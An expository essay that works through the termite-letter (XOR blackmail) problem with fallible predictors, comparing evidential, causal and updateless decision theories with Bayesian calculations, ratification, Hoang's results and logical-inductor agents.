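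A predictor who is never wrong needs either an agent who responds deterministically or access to the random bits the agent uses. Yudkowsky and Soares set their story of Death in Damascus in a deterministic world, where Death can foresee even a pseudorandom choice, one that looks random to the agent but comes from a fixed computation. They later offer the agent a truly random coin, which is valuable because Death can then no longer always predict her choice. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) formally models the same escape, in a version where Death may also toss a coin. EDT recommends that the agent use her coin in that model.

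If the predictor does have access to her random bits, he stays perfect, but the letter changes the odds of her coin toss even though nobody has touched the coin. Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the coin is fair. A letter comes if the coin will land heads and the house is sound, or if it will land tails and the house is infested. The first case has a probability of 49.5% and the second 0.5%, so once the letter has come, she should be 99% confident of heads. She can also infer from the toss, with certainty, whether she has termites, which is a problem for an agent who randomizes in order to learn what her acts do.

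Some causal theorists would deny that a predictor can foresee everything an agent does. Gallow discusses a view he finds in work by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, on which a deliberating agent has an unpredictable will that can interrupt the normal course of causes. On this view, "letter, termites, pays" is a real possibility, which occurs when the agent's will interrupts those causes after the predictor has made his forecast. But a predictor who can't foresee what her will does isn't perfect. Gallow rejects the view because he thinks free choices have past causes and are predictable from them. He can therefore keep the perfect predictor, and on his account the agent only imagines the unforeseen payment.

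### Small errors and cosmic rays

The obvious fix is to let the predictor occasionally be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein call it a common misconception that problems like Newcomb's need a perfect predictor. They point out that an artificial agent could face such a problem with its own programmers, if the programmers knew the agent well enough to predict its choices 90% of the time.

Let *ε* be the predictor's error rate and *q* the agent's self-credence, meaning the probability she gives to paying if the letter comes. Suppose that his errors are equally likely whatever the state of the house and whatever her response would be. The eight combinations then have these probabilities:

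| | Letter | No letter |
|---|---|---|
| Termites, would pay | *pqε* | *pq*(1 − *ε*) |
| Termites, would refuse | *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *ε*) | *p*(1 − *q*)*ε* |
| No termites, would pay | (1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *ε*) | (1 − *p*)*qε* |
| No termites, would refuse | (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*ε* | (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *ε*) |

If *ε* is zero, four of the eight entries are zero. If *ε* is small but positive, and *p* and *q* lie strictly between 0 and 1, all eight are positive. The combination that a CDT agent imagines is then unlikely rather than impossible. A refuser with a sound house occasionally gets a letter, and so does an agent who inspects her house and pays only if she finds termites, so we can ask what each should do with it. This does not settle how large *ε* must be to change anyone's decision.

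If an agent is certain that she will refuse, the predictor's errors don't give paying a positive probability. Her *q* is zero, so the four entries with "would pay" are zero whatever *ε* is. To give paying a positive probability, we have to make her own behaviour uncertain, perhaps with a small chance that she does something other than what she decided.

Yudkowsky and Soares use their cosmic ray problem to argue that this kind of uncertainty doesn't save EDT. This is the earlier choice between $1 and $100, in which a ray very rarely reverses the agent's decision and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, then a ray has struck her in nearly all the cases where she takes the $100. Both acts have positive probability, so the probabilities conditional on each act are well defined. But conditional on taking the $100, she expects to need the check-up, so she takes the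 $1.

This happens only if she is almost certain that she would take the $1. Suppose a ray strikes once in a million choices. Taking the $1 looks better only if she thinks that, given that she takes the $100, there is at least a 9.9% chance that a ray was responsible. To think that, she must be about 99.999% confident that she would take the $1 if no ray struck. A less confident agent takes the $100. An agent who is equally confident that she would take the $100 worries instead that a ray would be responsible if she took the $1, so she avoids the $1 and loses nothing by doing so.

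A defender of EDT could fairly ask why an agent who likes money would be so confident that she will choose badly. But once she has that confidence, her behaviour confirms it. In a similar example, Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would pay to be reset after taking the best action, because only cosmic rays could have made it take that action. They argue that conditional probabilities include information about what might cause an act, which is irrelevant when the agent wants to know what would follow from it.

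Cosmic rays also complicate the termite letter. An EDT agent might be certain that she would decide to refuse, and expect to pay only if a ray strikes her. Suppose first that the predictor can foresee the rays. If she gets a letter and pays, her house must be free of termites. Paying $1,000, plus another $1,000 for a check-up, is far better than having termites, so she decides to pay. Her belief that she would refuse is therefore false.

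Now suppose that the predictor reads only her decision procedure and knows nothing about rays. He always forecasts a refusal, so he writes only when she has termites. If a ray makes her pay, she loses the $1,000 and still has termites. Paying is now bad news, so she refuses, and her belief about herself turns out to be true. An EDT agent who starts with the same beliefs about herself therefore pays the first predictor, who is never wrong, but refuses the second, who is wrong only when a ray strikes, once in a million times.

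## When the predictor is occasionally wrong

An updateless agent refuses to pay the predictor however often he is wrong. An EDT agent pays only if the predictor is accurate enough. In the termite story, accuracy barely better than a coin toss can be enough, but in the stock-market story he must be right about 99.8% of the time. These thresholds are calculated from a simple model of the predictor's errors, an exercise that Yudkowsky and Soares leave to the reader. The other figures below are calculated the same way, except where they come from a named work.

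In this model the predictor always knows whether the house has termites, but his forecast of the homeowner's response is wrong with probability *ε* in every case, as before. He sends the letter when he believes that exactly one of the two conditions holds. Some of his letters will be false, so he is honest only in the sense that he believes what he writes. The homeowner knows *ε*, but she can't tell from what she knows about herself whether he is wrong in her case (an assumption that fails if he forecasts only from what she already knows).

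The same model also covers mistakes about whether the house has termites. If these are independent of the predictor's mistakes about the agent, he wrongly sends or withholds a letter only when he makes exactly one of the two mistakes, because two mistakes cancel out. Two error rates of 1% therefore have the same effect as a single rate of 1.98%.

### Refusing at every error rate

With *p* for the prior chance of termites, *D* for the damage and *c* for the payment, the two policies compare as follows:

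| House and forecast | Chance | Payer loses | Refuser loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termites, forecast right | *p*(1 − *ε*) | *D* | *D* |
| Termites, forecast wrong | *pε* | *D* + *c* | *D* |
| No termites, forecast right | (1 − *p*)(1 − *ε*) | *c* | nothing |
| No termites, forecast wrong | (1 − *p*)*ε* | nothing | nothing |

The payer never does better than the refuser, and in two of the four rows she does worse by *c*. Her policy therefore adds an expected loss of

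*c*[(1 − *p*)(1 − *ε*) + *pε*].

If *p* and *ε* are both 1%, the expected extra loss from paying is $980.20, compared with $990 for a perfect predictor. Out of 10,000 payers, 99 with sound houses get no letter because the predictor wrongly expects them to refuse, while one with termites gets a letter by mistake and pays in addition to bearing the termite damage. If the predictor does no better than chance, the expected extra loss is $500 whatever the prior probability of termites.

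The predictor might make more mistakes about people whose houses are infested, perhaps because worried people are harder to read. If he is wrong half the time about them and 1% of the time about everyone else, the extra loss rises to $985.10, because more payers with termites get letters. In general, the extra loss is *c* times the chance that a payer gets a letter, so no pattern of errors can make it negative. This still assumes that being a payer is no evidence about termites before the letter comes.

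The error rate can reverse the decision in other blackmail cases, such as the ordinary blackmail described earlier, in which a program will publish ruinous information unless the victim wires $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that 0.09% of the time, the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A refuser then loses $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, or $900 on average. A payer always loses $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. The two policies break even at an error rate of 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent would pay at 0.011%, but this is probably a slip for 0.11%, since a refuser would lose only $110 on average at 0.011%.

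A mistaken prediction has a much worse outcome in *Bomb*, a thought experiment discussed in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*. An agent can go right, which is safe but costs $100, or go left for free. The predictor puts a deadly bomb on the left if he expects her to go right, and leaves a note telling her so. He is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. An FDT agent goes left even after reading the note, which kills her when he has made a mistake. The post defends going left because the policy does well in every other case. A mistaken termite letter does no harm to an agent who refuses to pay, because her house is sound and she keeps her money, so she doesn't have to weigh a rare disaster against a common gain.

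### How accurate the predictor must be for EDT to pay

An EDT agent starts from the letter in her hand. Bayes' rule gives her these probabilities:

*P*(termites | letter, pay) = *pε* / [*pε* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *ε*)]

*P*(termites | letter, refuse) = *p*(1 − *ε*) / [*p*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *p*)*ε*].

Suppose the prior probability of termites, *p*, and the predictor's error rate, *ε*, are both 1%. Given the letter, the probability of termites is about 1 in 9,800 if the recipient pays and exactly 50% if she refuses. If she follows evidential decision theory, she pays, because she expects to lose about $1,102 if she pays, including $102 for the remaining risk of termites, and $500,000 if she refuses.

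She pays whenever the second probability exceeds the first by more than *c*/*D*. Write *L* for the chance that a refuser gets a letter, *p*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *p*)*ε*. The chance that a payer gets one is 1 − *L*, and the condition for paying becomes

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*ε*) / [*L*(1 − *L*)] > *c*/*D*.

The left side is zero when the predictor is guessing and rises to 1 as his accuracy approaches 100%. So if she is unsure about the termites and the price is below the damage, she pays whenever his accuracy is above some threshold. The table gives that threshold for three sets of numbers. The 1% prior for termites is an assumption. The middle row uses the smaller sums from Melas Kyriazi's lecture, where termites cost 100 and the predictor asks for 10.

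| Version | Prior *p* | Payment as a share of damage | EDT pays above this accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termites | 1% | 0.1% | 51.3% |
| Melas Kyriazi's lecture | 10% | 10% | 63.3% |
| Stock market | 0.4% | 66.7% | 99.8% |

Most of the gap between the first and last rows comes from the price relative to the possible loss. The homeowner would pay a thousandth of the possible damage, so paying only has to lower her probability of termites by 0.1 percentage points. The stock-market agent would pay two thirds of the possible loss, so paying has to lower its probability of a scandal by about 67 points. Using the stock market's prior of 0.4% in the termite case would raise that threshold only to 53.1%, and using a 1% prior in the stock-market case would lower that threshold only to 99.5%.

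The prior matters because false letters can outnumber true ones when the feared event is rare. Before the message comes, the odds against a scandal are 249 to 1. To be two thirds sure of a scandal after deciding to refuse, the stock-market agent needs a message that is 498 times as likely if there is a scandal as if there isn't, so the researcher can be wrong only about once in 499 forecasts. A prior close to certainty also raises the accuracy needed. A homeowner who is 99% sure that she has termites needs the same 51.3% accuracy as one who is 99% sure that she doesn't.

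Soares and Fallenstein assume a perfect predictor "for simplicity", but their example depends on that assumption. If the researcher were right only 90% of the time, the accuracy they give the programmers elsewhere, an EDT agent would estimate a 3.5% chance of a scandal if it refused, and an expected loss of about $5.2 million. This is far less than the $100 million demanded, so the EDT agent would refuse too, and the example would no longer distinguish the theories.

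In the MIRI exchange, Soares correctly says that 99% accuracy is enough to make an EDT agent pay with the termite story's numbers, though at the same accuracy an EDT agent would refuse in the stock-market story. He adds that 51% would probably be enough if termites cost sufficiently more than the payment. With a 1% prior for termites, an EDT agent would pay at most $792 at 51% accuracy, so the usual $1,000 is slightly too much. The agent would pay $1,000 if termites cost more than about $1.26 million, or if the prior were about 1.3%.

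"Right 99% of the time" could also mean that 99% of the letters are true, among payers and refusers alike. Paying would then lower the chance of termites from 99% to 1%, and EDT would pay in both stories. But this requires a much better forecaster. With a 1% prior chance of termites, he could mistake a refuser with a sound house for a payer only about once in 9,800 times, because sound houses far outnumber infested ones. A problem with a fallible predictor must therefore specify whether the error rate applies to his forecasts or to his letters.

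A homeowner who follows EDT can also pay when the predictor makes more mistakes about infested houses than about sound ones. Given the letter, paying is evidence that the house has no termites as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%. If the rates are 50% for infested houses and 1% for sound ones, the chance of termites given the letter is about 0.5% if she pays and 34% if she refuses, so she pays at the usual price.

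*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents XOR blackmail as a case where the usual defences of EDT fail because the correlation between a bad choice and a good outcome is perfect. In the model used here, an EDT agent pays even when the correlation is much weaker. At a 1% error rate, half the refusers who get a letter have sound houses, yet she would still pay up to about $499,900.

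### What a refuser learns from the letter

The letter gives refusers the free warning that Yudkowsky describes. That warning is conclusive when the predictor is perfect, but it can be quite weak if the predictor makes mistakes.

Suppose there are 10,000 refusers, 100 of them with termites, and the predictor's error rate is 1%. He correctly writes to 99 of the 100. He also mistakes 99 of the 9,900 refusers with sound houses for payers and writes to them too. A refuser who gets one of these 198 letters has a 50% chance of termites, as she would whenever the error rate equals the prior probability of termites. At an error rate of 0.1% her chance would be 91%, and at 10% about 8%.

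Half of those 198 letters are false. If he dealt with 10,000 payers instead, 9,801 of his 9,802 letters would be true, so a good reputation among payers would be little evidence that his letters to refusers are true.

Yudkowsky's looser sending rule, which lets the predictor withhold true letters, can make the letter even weaker evidence of termites. Suppose the predictor writes to everyone with a sound house who he predicts will pay, but to only one in ten of those with termites who he predicts will refuse. With a 1% error rate and a 1% prior chance of termites, a refuser who gets a letter has only a 9% chance of having termites, because most refusers who get letters have sound houses and were mistaken for payers.

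A weak warning can be worth having if the homeowner can act on it, though the standard story doesn't let her. Suppose an inspection costs $2,000 and finding termites early saves $100,000. With a 1% prior probability of termites and no letter-writer, an inspection isn't worth the money. Under the strict sending rule, a perfect predictor's warnings would be worth $980 on average to a refuser before she knows whether she will get one. With a 1% error rate, they would be worth $950.40. Of the $29.60 difference, $19.80 is the average cost of inspecting sound houses, and $9.80 is the average saving lost when the predictor fails to report an infestation.

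False alarms may also lead people to ignore later warnings. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, mention a rig where someone had switched off the general safety alarm so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at 3 a.m. Switching it off may have raised the death toll in a disaster there. A refuser who has paid for several needless inspections might likewise start throwing the letters away.

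Under the strict rule, getting no letter is as good a warning for payers as getting one is for refusers. If *p* and *ε* are both 1%, a payer who knows the predictor is at work and gets no letter has a 50% chance of termites, the same as a refuser who gets one. The possibility of an inspection therefore adds the same value to either policy, and refusing is still better by $980.20.

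## When the predictor knows the agent better than the agent does

Suppose a homeowner is 99.9% sure that she would refuse to pay, and the predictor knows only that figure about her. If he forecasts "pay" at random with probability 1 in 1,000, and "refuse" otherwise, he is right about her 99.8% of the time. If she follows EDT, she still refuses to pay him, because his forecast contains nothing about her that she doesn't already know. But an EDT agent who has no idea what she will do pays a predictor who is right only 55% of the time, provided that whatever makes him better than chance is something she can't see. The accuracy thresholds worked out so far don't show this, because they were derived by assuming that he is wrong equally often about payers and refusers, whatever they know about themselves.

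### What the agent already knows

In the termite story, the agent's paying is evidence about termites only because it is evidence about the forecast. The predictor knows whether the house has termites, so once the letter has arrived, a forecast that she will pay means the house has none, and a forecast that she will refuse means it has them.

The homeowner above is in this position. Write *q* for her self-credence and *p* for the prior chance of termites, as before, and suppose the predictor makes his forecast by drawing a ball from an urn in which a fraction *q* of the balls are marked "pay". She knows *q* as well as he does. Whether she goes on to pay says nothing about which ball he drew, so her self-credence screens off the forecast from her act: once she knows *q*, the act is uninformative about the forecast. Her probability of termites after reading the letter is

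*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*],

whether she pays or refuses. If *p* is 1% and *q* is 50%, this comes to 1%, so the letter is worthless as a warning. If *q* is 0.1%, it comes to 91%. She then has good reason to worry, but she has the same reason whatever she does, and paying just costs her $1,000.

A predictor who rounds, forecasting refusal for everyone whose self-credence is below 50%, does even better than one who draws from an urn. He is right about this homeowner 99.9% of the time, and a letter from him proves that she has termites. An EDT agent still refuses to pay him. The same thing can happen to an agent built from a logical inductor (a program that learns to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about its own output) if the predictor relies on the same program.

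### A dial from guessing to copying

To give the predictor a measured advantage, suppose that with probability *k* his forecast copies the response she would actually give, and that otherwise he draws it from *q* as before. Whether he copies has nothing to do with termites. He then forecasts payment with probability *k* + (1 − *k*)*q* if she would pay and (1 − *k*)*q* if she would refuse, and these differ by exactly *k*. Bayes' rule gives

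*P*(termites | letter, pay) = *p*(1 − *k*)(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *k*)(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)(*k* + (1 − *k*)*q*)]

*P*(termites | letter, refuse) = *p*[1 − (1 − *k*)*q*] / [*p*(1 − (1 − *k*)*q*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*)*q*].

With a 1% prior chance of termites and the usual sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the results are:

| Self-credence *q* | Copying *k* | Forecast right | Termites if she pays | Termites if she refuses | EDT |
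|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 1% | 1% | refuse |
| 50% | 0.1 | 55% | 0.8% | 1.2% | pay |
| 50% | 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% | pay |
| 0.1% | 0 | 99.80% | 91% | 91% | refuse |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 99.82% | 8% | 92% | pay |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% | pay |

When *q* is 50% and *k* is 0.1, paying is slight evidence that she has no termites. It lowers her chance of termites by 0.4 percentage points, but termites would cost her $1,000,000, so that reduction is worth about $4,000 and she pays the $1,000. She would pay whenever *k* is above about 0.025.

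An agent is much easier to exploit when she is nearly sure she will refuse. With *q* at 0.1%, the predictor hardly ever forecasts payment unless he has copied her decision to pay. At *k* = 0.1, he forecasts payment 10.09% of the time if she would pay and 0.09% if she would refuse. Paying therefore makes a forecast of payment 112 times as likely, which also makes a sound house more likely. She would pay more than $800,000, and she would pay the usual $1,000 even if he copied only about one response in 82,000.

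The effect is just as strong in the stock-market version. There, an EDT agent with a self-credence of 50% pays only if *k* is at least 99.6%, while one with a self-credence of 0.1% pays if *k* is at least about 2.4%. From the message alone, the second agent would be about 80% sure of a scandal, so conditioning on paying can lower that credence a lot.

A predictor's advantage, *k*, is one minus the sum of two error rates. These are the chance that he is wrong if the homeowner pays and the chance that he is wrong if she refuses, both as she would estimate them given everything she knows about herself. The urn predictor is wrong about this homeowner 99.9% of the time if she pays and 0.1% of the time if she refuses. These rates add up to 100%, so his advantage is zero, and his overall accuracy looks impressive only because she rarely pays. A predictor with a 1% error rate in both cases has a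 *k* of 98%.

### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells's defence of EDT, which the letter was designed to defeat, relies on screening off. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) illustrates the idea with a version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose you feel a tickle in your left little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. Once you know whether you feel the tickle, your choice of boxes gives you no further evidence about the money, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

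Nobody gets such a convenient tickle, but Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a "metatickle" instead, which is a proposition about her own beliefs and desires. He assumed that whatever makes a rational person's choice predictable must work by giving her beliefs and desires that favour that choice. If she knows those beliefs and desires, she already has the information that her choice would otherwise give her. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes his conclusion that EDT "will deliver correct prescriptions" for an agent who monitors her deliberation properly.

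Suppose a homeowner thinks she is equally likely to be the kind of person who pays such letters 90% of the time or the kind who pays 10% of the time. The predictor knows which kind she is and forecasts payment with the matching probability. The chance that he forecast payment is 82% if she pays, because she is then probably the 90% kind, and 18% if she refuses. With a 1% prior, her probability of termites given the letter is 0.2% if she pays and 4.4% if she refuses, so by EDT's standards paying is worth almost $42,000 to her. If she instead learns by introspection which kind she is before deciding, her choice gives her no further evidence about termites, and she refuses.

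Yudkowsky and Soares write that the tickle defence doesn't help an EDT agent "in the slightest" with the letter, because she pays "even if she has perfect self-knowledge". This is right for the infallible predictor they assume, as long as "perfect self-knowledge" means knowing all her beliefs and desires while still having some doubt about what she will do. The predictor has no such doubt, so his *k* is 1.

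Replacing the perfect predictor with a fallible one can reverse EDT's verdict. If the predictor works only from the agent's beliefs and desires, as Eells had in mind, an EDT agent with complete self-knowledge refuses to pay. The letter connects her response to an outside fact, such as termites, only through the forecast. Given her self-knowledge, her act is no evidence about the forecast, so it is no evidence about termites either.

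How much self-knowledge real agents have is a separate question. Huttegger calls the treatment of deliberation by Eells and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey "somewhat cavalier", because Eells's basic argument leaves unclear where the agent's relevant beliefs and desires come from, and whether she starts with them or reaches them by thinking. An observant predictor might well have some advantage over a homeowner with a vague sense of her own habits.

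### Predictors believed to know more

In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) works out how much more a predictor has to know than the agent. He treats an agent as two systems, one that forms beliefs and one that makes decisions, so that the first can be unsure what the second will do. The belief-forming system ranks each act by the expected reward conditional on it. Hoang calls these rankings "counterfactual" preferences, but he calculates them as EDT does.

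In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has the agent's prior, all of her data, and perhaps more data. The predictor uses these to form a credence *ω* that she will take only the opaque box, then tosses a coin weighted to land heads with probability *ω*. If it lands heads, the predictor puts the large prize in that box.

Let *q* now be her own credence that she will take one box. Since he knows everything she does, she would adopt his *ω* if she learned it, so *q* must be the average of the values of *ω* she thinks possible. Let σ² be their variance, which measures how far she expects his opinion to differ from hers. Taking one box is evidence that *ω* was high, and taking both is evidence that it was low. Hoang proves that

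*P*(large prize | one box) = *q* + σ²/*q*

*P*(large prize | both boxes) = *q* − σ²/(1 − *q*).

The gap between them is σ²/[*q*(1 − *q*)]. If the small prize is *r* and the large one is *R*, the belief-forming system prefers one box exactly when

*r*/*R* ≤ σ²/[*q*(1 − *q*)].

If she thinks the predictor has only her own data, σ² is zero and she prefers both boxes however small *r* is.

Hoang's ratio generalizes the dial *k*. In the dial model, the variance is *kq*(1 − *q*), so the ratio is *k*. For the homeowner who pays either 10% or 90% of the time, the variance is 0.16 and *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.25, so the ratio is 64%, the gap between the 82% and 18% found above. The ratio can therefore replace *k* in the termite letter too.

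With the usual sums, an EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem if *k* is at least 0.1%, whatever her self-credence. At a self-credence of 50%, she pays the termite predictor only if *k* is above 2.5%. Against a predictor with a *k* of 1%, she therefore takes one box and refuses to pay, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend against reliable predictors. This agreement depends on the sums and disappears if the termite predictor asks for $300. Against a predictor with no advantage, she takes both boxes and refuses to pay. An evidentialist who uses the tickle defence to avoid paying therefore gives up the million in Newcomb's problem against the same kind of predictor.

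Hoang also considers a "quasi-omniscient" predictor, who the agent believes is always nearly certain of what she will do, whichever option she chooses. She then prefers to take one box, provided the predictor's remaining doubt is much smaller than both *q* and 1 − *q*. A predictor who is always at least 99% sure can fail this condition, since a homeowner who is 99.9% sure of what she will do may already know as much as the predictor does.

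It is unrealistic to assume that the predictor has all of the agent's data, and Hoang leaves open what happens when each knows things the other doesn't. He conjectures that the same pattern holds, with more data on the predictor's side favouring one box. In his example, a philosopher who has put Newcomb's problem to generations of students might predict this year's students' choices better than they could themselves, without access to their private thoughts.

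A further theorem concerns a predictor who knows only what the agent's belief-forming system knows. He sets out *n* boxes and puts a prize in the first one that she gives a probability of at most 1/*n* of choosing. At least one box must qualify. She can work out which one it is, but she still thinks it at most 1/*n* likely that she will choose it. With 100 boxes, she is at least 99% sure that she will choose a box she can already tell doesn't hold the prize. The proof covers any agent that gives every option some probability, so Hoang concludes that no decision algorithm can guarantee the act with the best conditional expectation in every problem. This predictor doesn't need to know more than the agent because the prize depends directly on her credence about her own choice, whereas in the termite story he must know more than she does before paying can look good.

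### Ratification

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the other defence, Jeffrey's ratification. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to the agent when she supposes that she has finally decided on it. Jeffrey's proposal separates deciding from doing, since an agent can decide to pay and then not do it. They argue that ratification can't help an EDT agent who receives the letter, because she pays "even if she knows she is going to pay up".

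Whether they are right depends on what the predictor foresees. Suppose that once in 1,000 times the homeowner does the opposite of what she has decided, and that the predictor always foresees the decision but never such a slip. If she supposes that she has decided to pay, the letter's arrival means that the house is sound, and it would still be sound if she slipped and kept her money. Refusing would leave her $1,000 better off, so paying isn't ratifiable. If she supposes instead that she has decided to refuse, the house is infested whether or not she slips, and refusing is again $1,000 better. Refusing is the only ratifiable act, so she refuses, even though this predictor is right 99.9% of the time.

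If the predictor also foresees the agent's slips, the result changes. If she has decided to pay, actually paying means her house is sound and slipping means it is infested, so paying is ratifiable. If she has decided to refuse, slipping into payment would still mean a sound house, so refusing isn't ratifiable. She therefore pays, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The cosmic rays that occasionally reverse an agent's decision are slips of this kind, and this predictor's only advantage is that he can foresee them.

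Huttegger finds a similar boundary by modeling deliberation as a feedback loop, an idea he takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The agent's current guess about what she will do is evidence about the world, this evidence changes how good her options look, and that changes her guess. Huttegger alters one assumption in Skyrms's version and finds that EDT and CDT disagree only when an agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent. The homeowner whose predictor foresees her slips seems to fit that description.

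The loop need not end in a firm decision. Suppose the homeowner deliberates before any letter comes, and the predictor uses her final credence that she will pay. If *k* is 1% and she starts out almost sure she will refuse, EDT favours paying, so her credence rises. As it does, paying becomes weaker evidence that her house is sound, because likely payers who get letters nearly always have sound houses anyway. At a credence of about 31% the two acts look equally good, and above that refusing looks better. Neither act is therefore ratifiable, and the same is true for every *k* between roughly 0.001% and 9%. Below that range only refusing is ratifiable, and above it only paying is.

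Isaacs and Levinstein distrust ratifiability requirements partly because such requirements sometimes forbid every act, as this one does. They also doubt that the letter is the best case against EDT, since it needs such an exotic predictor. In the case they prefer, captors toss a fair coin to decide whether John will be tortured, then show him a light on each of two occasions. The light is red 90% of the time if he will be tortured and 10% of the time if he won't. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red too, after which the captors erase his memory. John is certain that he would respond to every red light in the same way. In a version where the lights also differ in brightness, his chance of torture on seeing red is about 87% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying only makes red lights more common. John's choice is evidence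 about what he does on the other occasion. Knowing his own inclinations can't screen off this evidence, because it comes from the choice itself. The case is therefore equivalent to *k* = 1, even though nobody predicts him. Isaacs and Levinstein concede, however, that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict.

### A version that separates the theories

Yudkowsky's telling of the *Termite dilemma* has an "excellent Predictor", but an excellent predictor may know no more about the homeowner than she does. Making him infallible ensures that he knows more than any agent with some doubt about herself, but it also brings back the impossible cases that make a perfect predictor awkward. The scenario needs a fallible predictor whose error rates stay the same given everything the homeowner knows about herself.

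Error rates of 1% for payers and for refusers are enough. An EDT agent then pays, whatever her self-credence, and would ratify paying, while CDT and updateless agents refuse. If she also has a one-in-1,000 chance of slipping, deciding in advance to refuse saves her about $978 on average. The full statement is:

1. A homeowner gives a 1% chance to termites that would cost her $1,000,000. She cannot inspect the house. Before any letter comes, being someone who would pay is no evidence about termites.
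2. If the letter comes, she decides whether to pay $1,000. Once in 1,000 times she does the opposite of what she has decided, so she is never certain what she will do.
3. A predictor finds out for certain whether there are termites. He then forecasts what she would actually do on receiving the letter, slips included. If she would pay, he is wrong 1% of the time, and if she would refuse, he is also wrong 1% of the time. These rates are the same whether or not the house has termites, and they hold given everything she knows when she chooses, including her beliefs, her desires and her self-credence.
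4. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or he forecasts that she would pay. The letter states this rule and asks for the money.
5. She knows all of the above, and she knows that she is the real homeowner rather than a model the predictor has built to make his forecast.

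## Agents that learn by trying both responses

The homeowner in that version knows the predictor's rule and his error rates before she opens the letter. Another kind of agent might have to learn what paying does by getting many letters and trying both responses. These trials resemble a randomized experiment, but they don't reveal that paying has no effect on disasters if the predictor foresees every trial. A disaster then follows each time the agent gets a letter and refuses, so even an agent designed to follow CDT comes to pay.

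### Reasoners that predict themselves

Such an agent needs probabilities for its own behaviour, and a logical inductor can supply them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Programs called traders buy and sell these shares. The prices form a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader that runs efficiently and risks only a limited loss can make unlimited profits. For example, an inductor that can't yet compute a late digit of π learns to assign a 10% probability to that digit being 7.

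A program's output is also a mathematical fact, so an inductor can assign probabilities to the actions of the agent it belongs to. It can also assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities, such as a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 80%. High confidence in such a sentence would make it false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that over a long series of these sentences the probability converges to 80%, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80% it will fall on.

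Replacing the 80% with a small number *x* gives a sentence that looks to the inductor like a coin toss with probability *x* of heads. An agent can use this sentence to decide when to explore, which means taking an act only to learn its results.

Garrabrant's post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why the agent needs to explore. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and one trader with most of the market's wealth bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly. The bet is void unless the agent takes the $10. The agent trusts the market and takes the $5, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time. An agent that explores sometimes takes the $10, and the trader then loses its money. Exploration also keeps the probability of every act above zero, which avoids the undefined values that an EDT agent faces when she is certain she will refuse. However,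 an agent that makes many decisions will sometimes make a terrible one by exploring.

Researchers have built two agents on this basis. LIEDT, the evidential one, picks the act with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. LICDT, the causal one, conditions on taking the act *while exploring*. The idea is that an act taken at random isn't evidence of anything else, so whatever follows it should be its effect. When they explore, both agents take whichever act they least expect of themselves, so they keep trying every act. Both agents are updateful because they add the letter to what they know before choosing.

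### How the causal agent comes to pay

Abram Demski worked out what these agents do when the problem repeats and a letter can arrive in any round. Each round has a 1% chance of a disaster that the agent can't foresee. The predictor knows whether the disaster will happen and exactly how the agent would respond to a letter, including any exploration. The predictor follows the usual sending rule, with the disaster in place of termites. The agent loses 2 units if the disaster happens and 1 unit if it pays.

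Suppose the agent explores 10% of the time, tries each response equally often, and uses a random bit fixed before any letter arrives. Out of 10,000 rounds, it explores in about 1,000:

| Exploratory response | Disaster? | Letter? | Rounds | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | no | yes | 495 | 1 |
| Would pay | yes | no | 5 | 2 |
| Would refuse | no | no | 495 | 0 |
| Would refuse | yes | yes | 5 | 2 |

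Whenever exploration makes LICDT pay after getting a letter, there is no disaster and it loses 1. Whenever exploration makes it refuse, there is a disaster and it loses 2. The inductor learns both patterns, since traders could otherwise profit from them. In the long run LICDT therefore pays whenever it gets a letter and isn't exploring, which is what Demski set out to prove. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent usually responds, because the table would be the same for an agent that started out refusing. The argument also doesn't show how long the learning takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that nobody can compute how fast their inductors converge.

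The exploration in this example is random, so over all 1,000 rounds, disasters are equally common whether the agent would pay or refuse. The results are biased because the agent considers only the rounds in which it receives a letter. A medical trial would be biased in the same way if the doctors looked only at treated patients who recovered and untreated patients who died. If the agent averaged over every exploratory round, with or without a letter, it would find that being a payer costs 1.01 per round and being a refuser costs 0.02. This is the updateless calculation, and an agent could do it from its own records if it knew how it would have responded in the rounds without a letter.

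LIEDT also pays. Once an agent has settled on one response, it takes the other only when it explores, so conditioning on exploration does not change what LIEDT expects from the other response.

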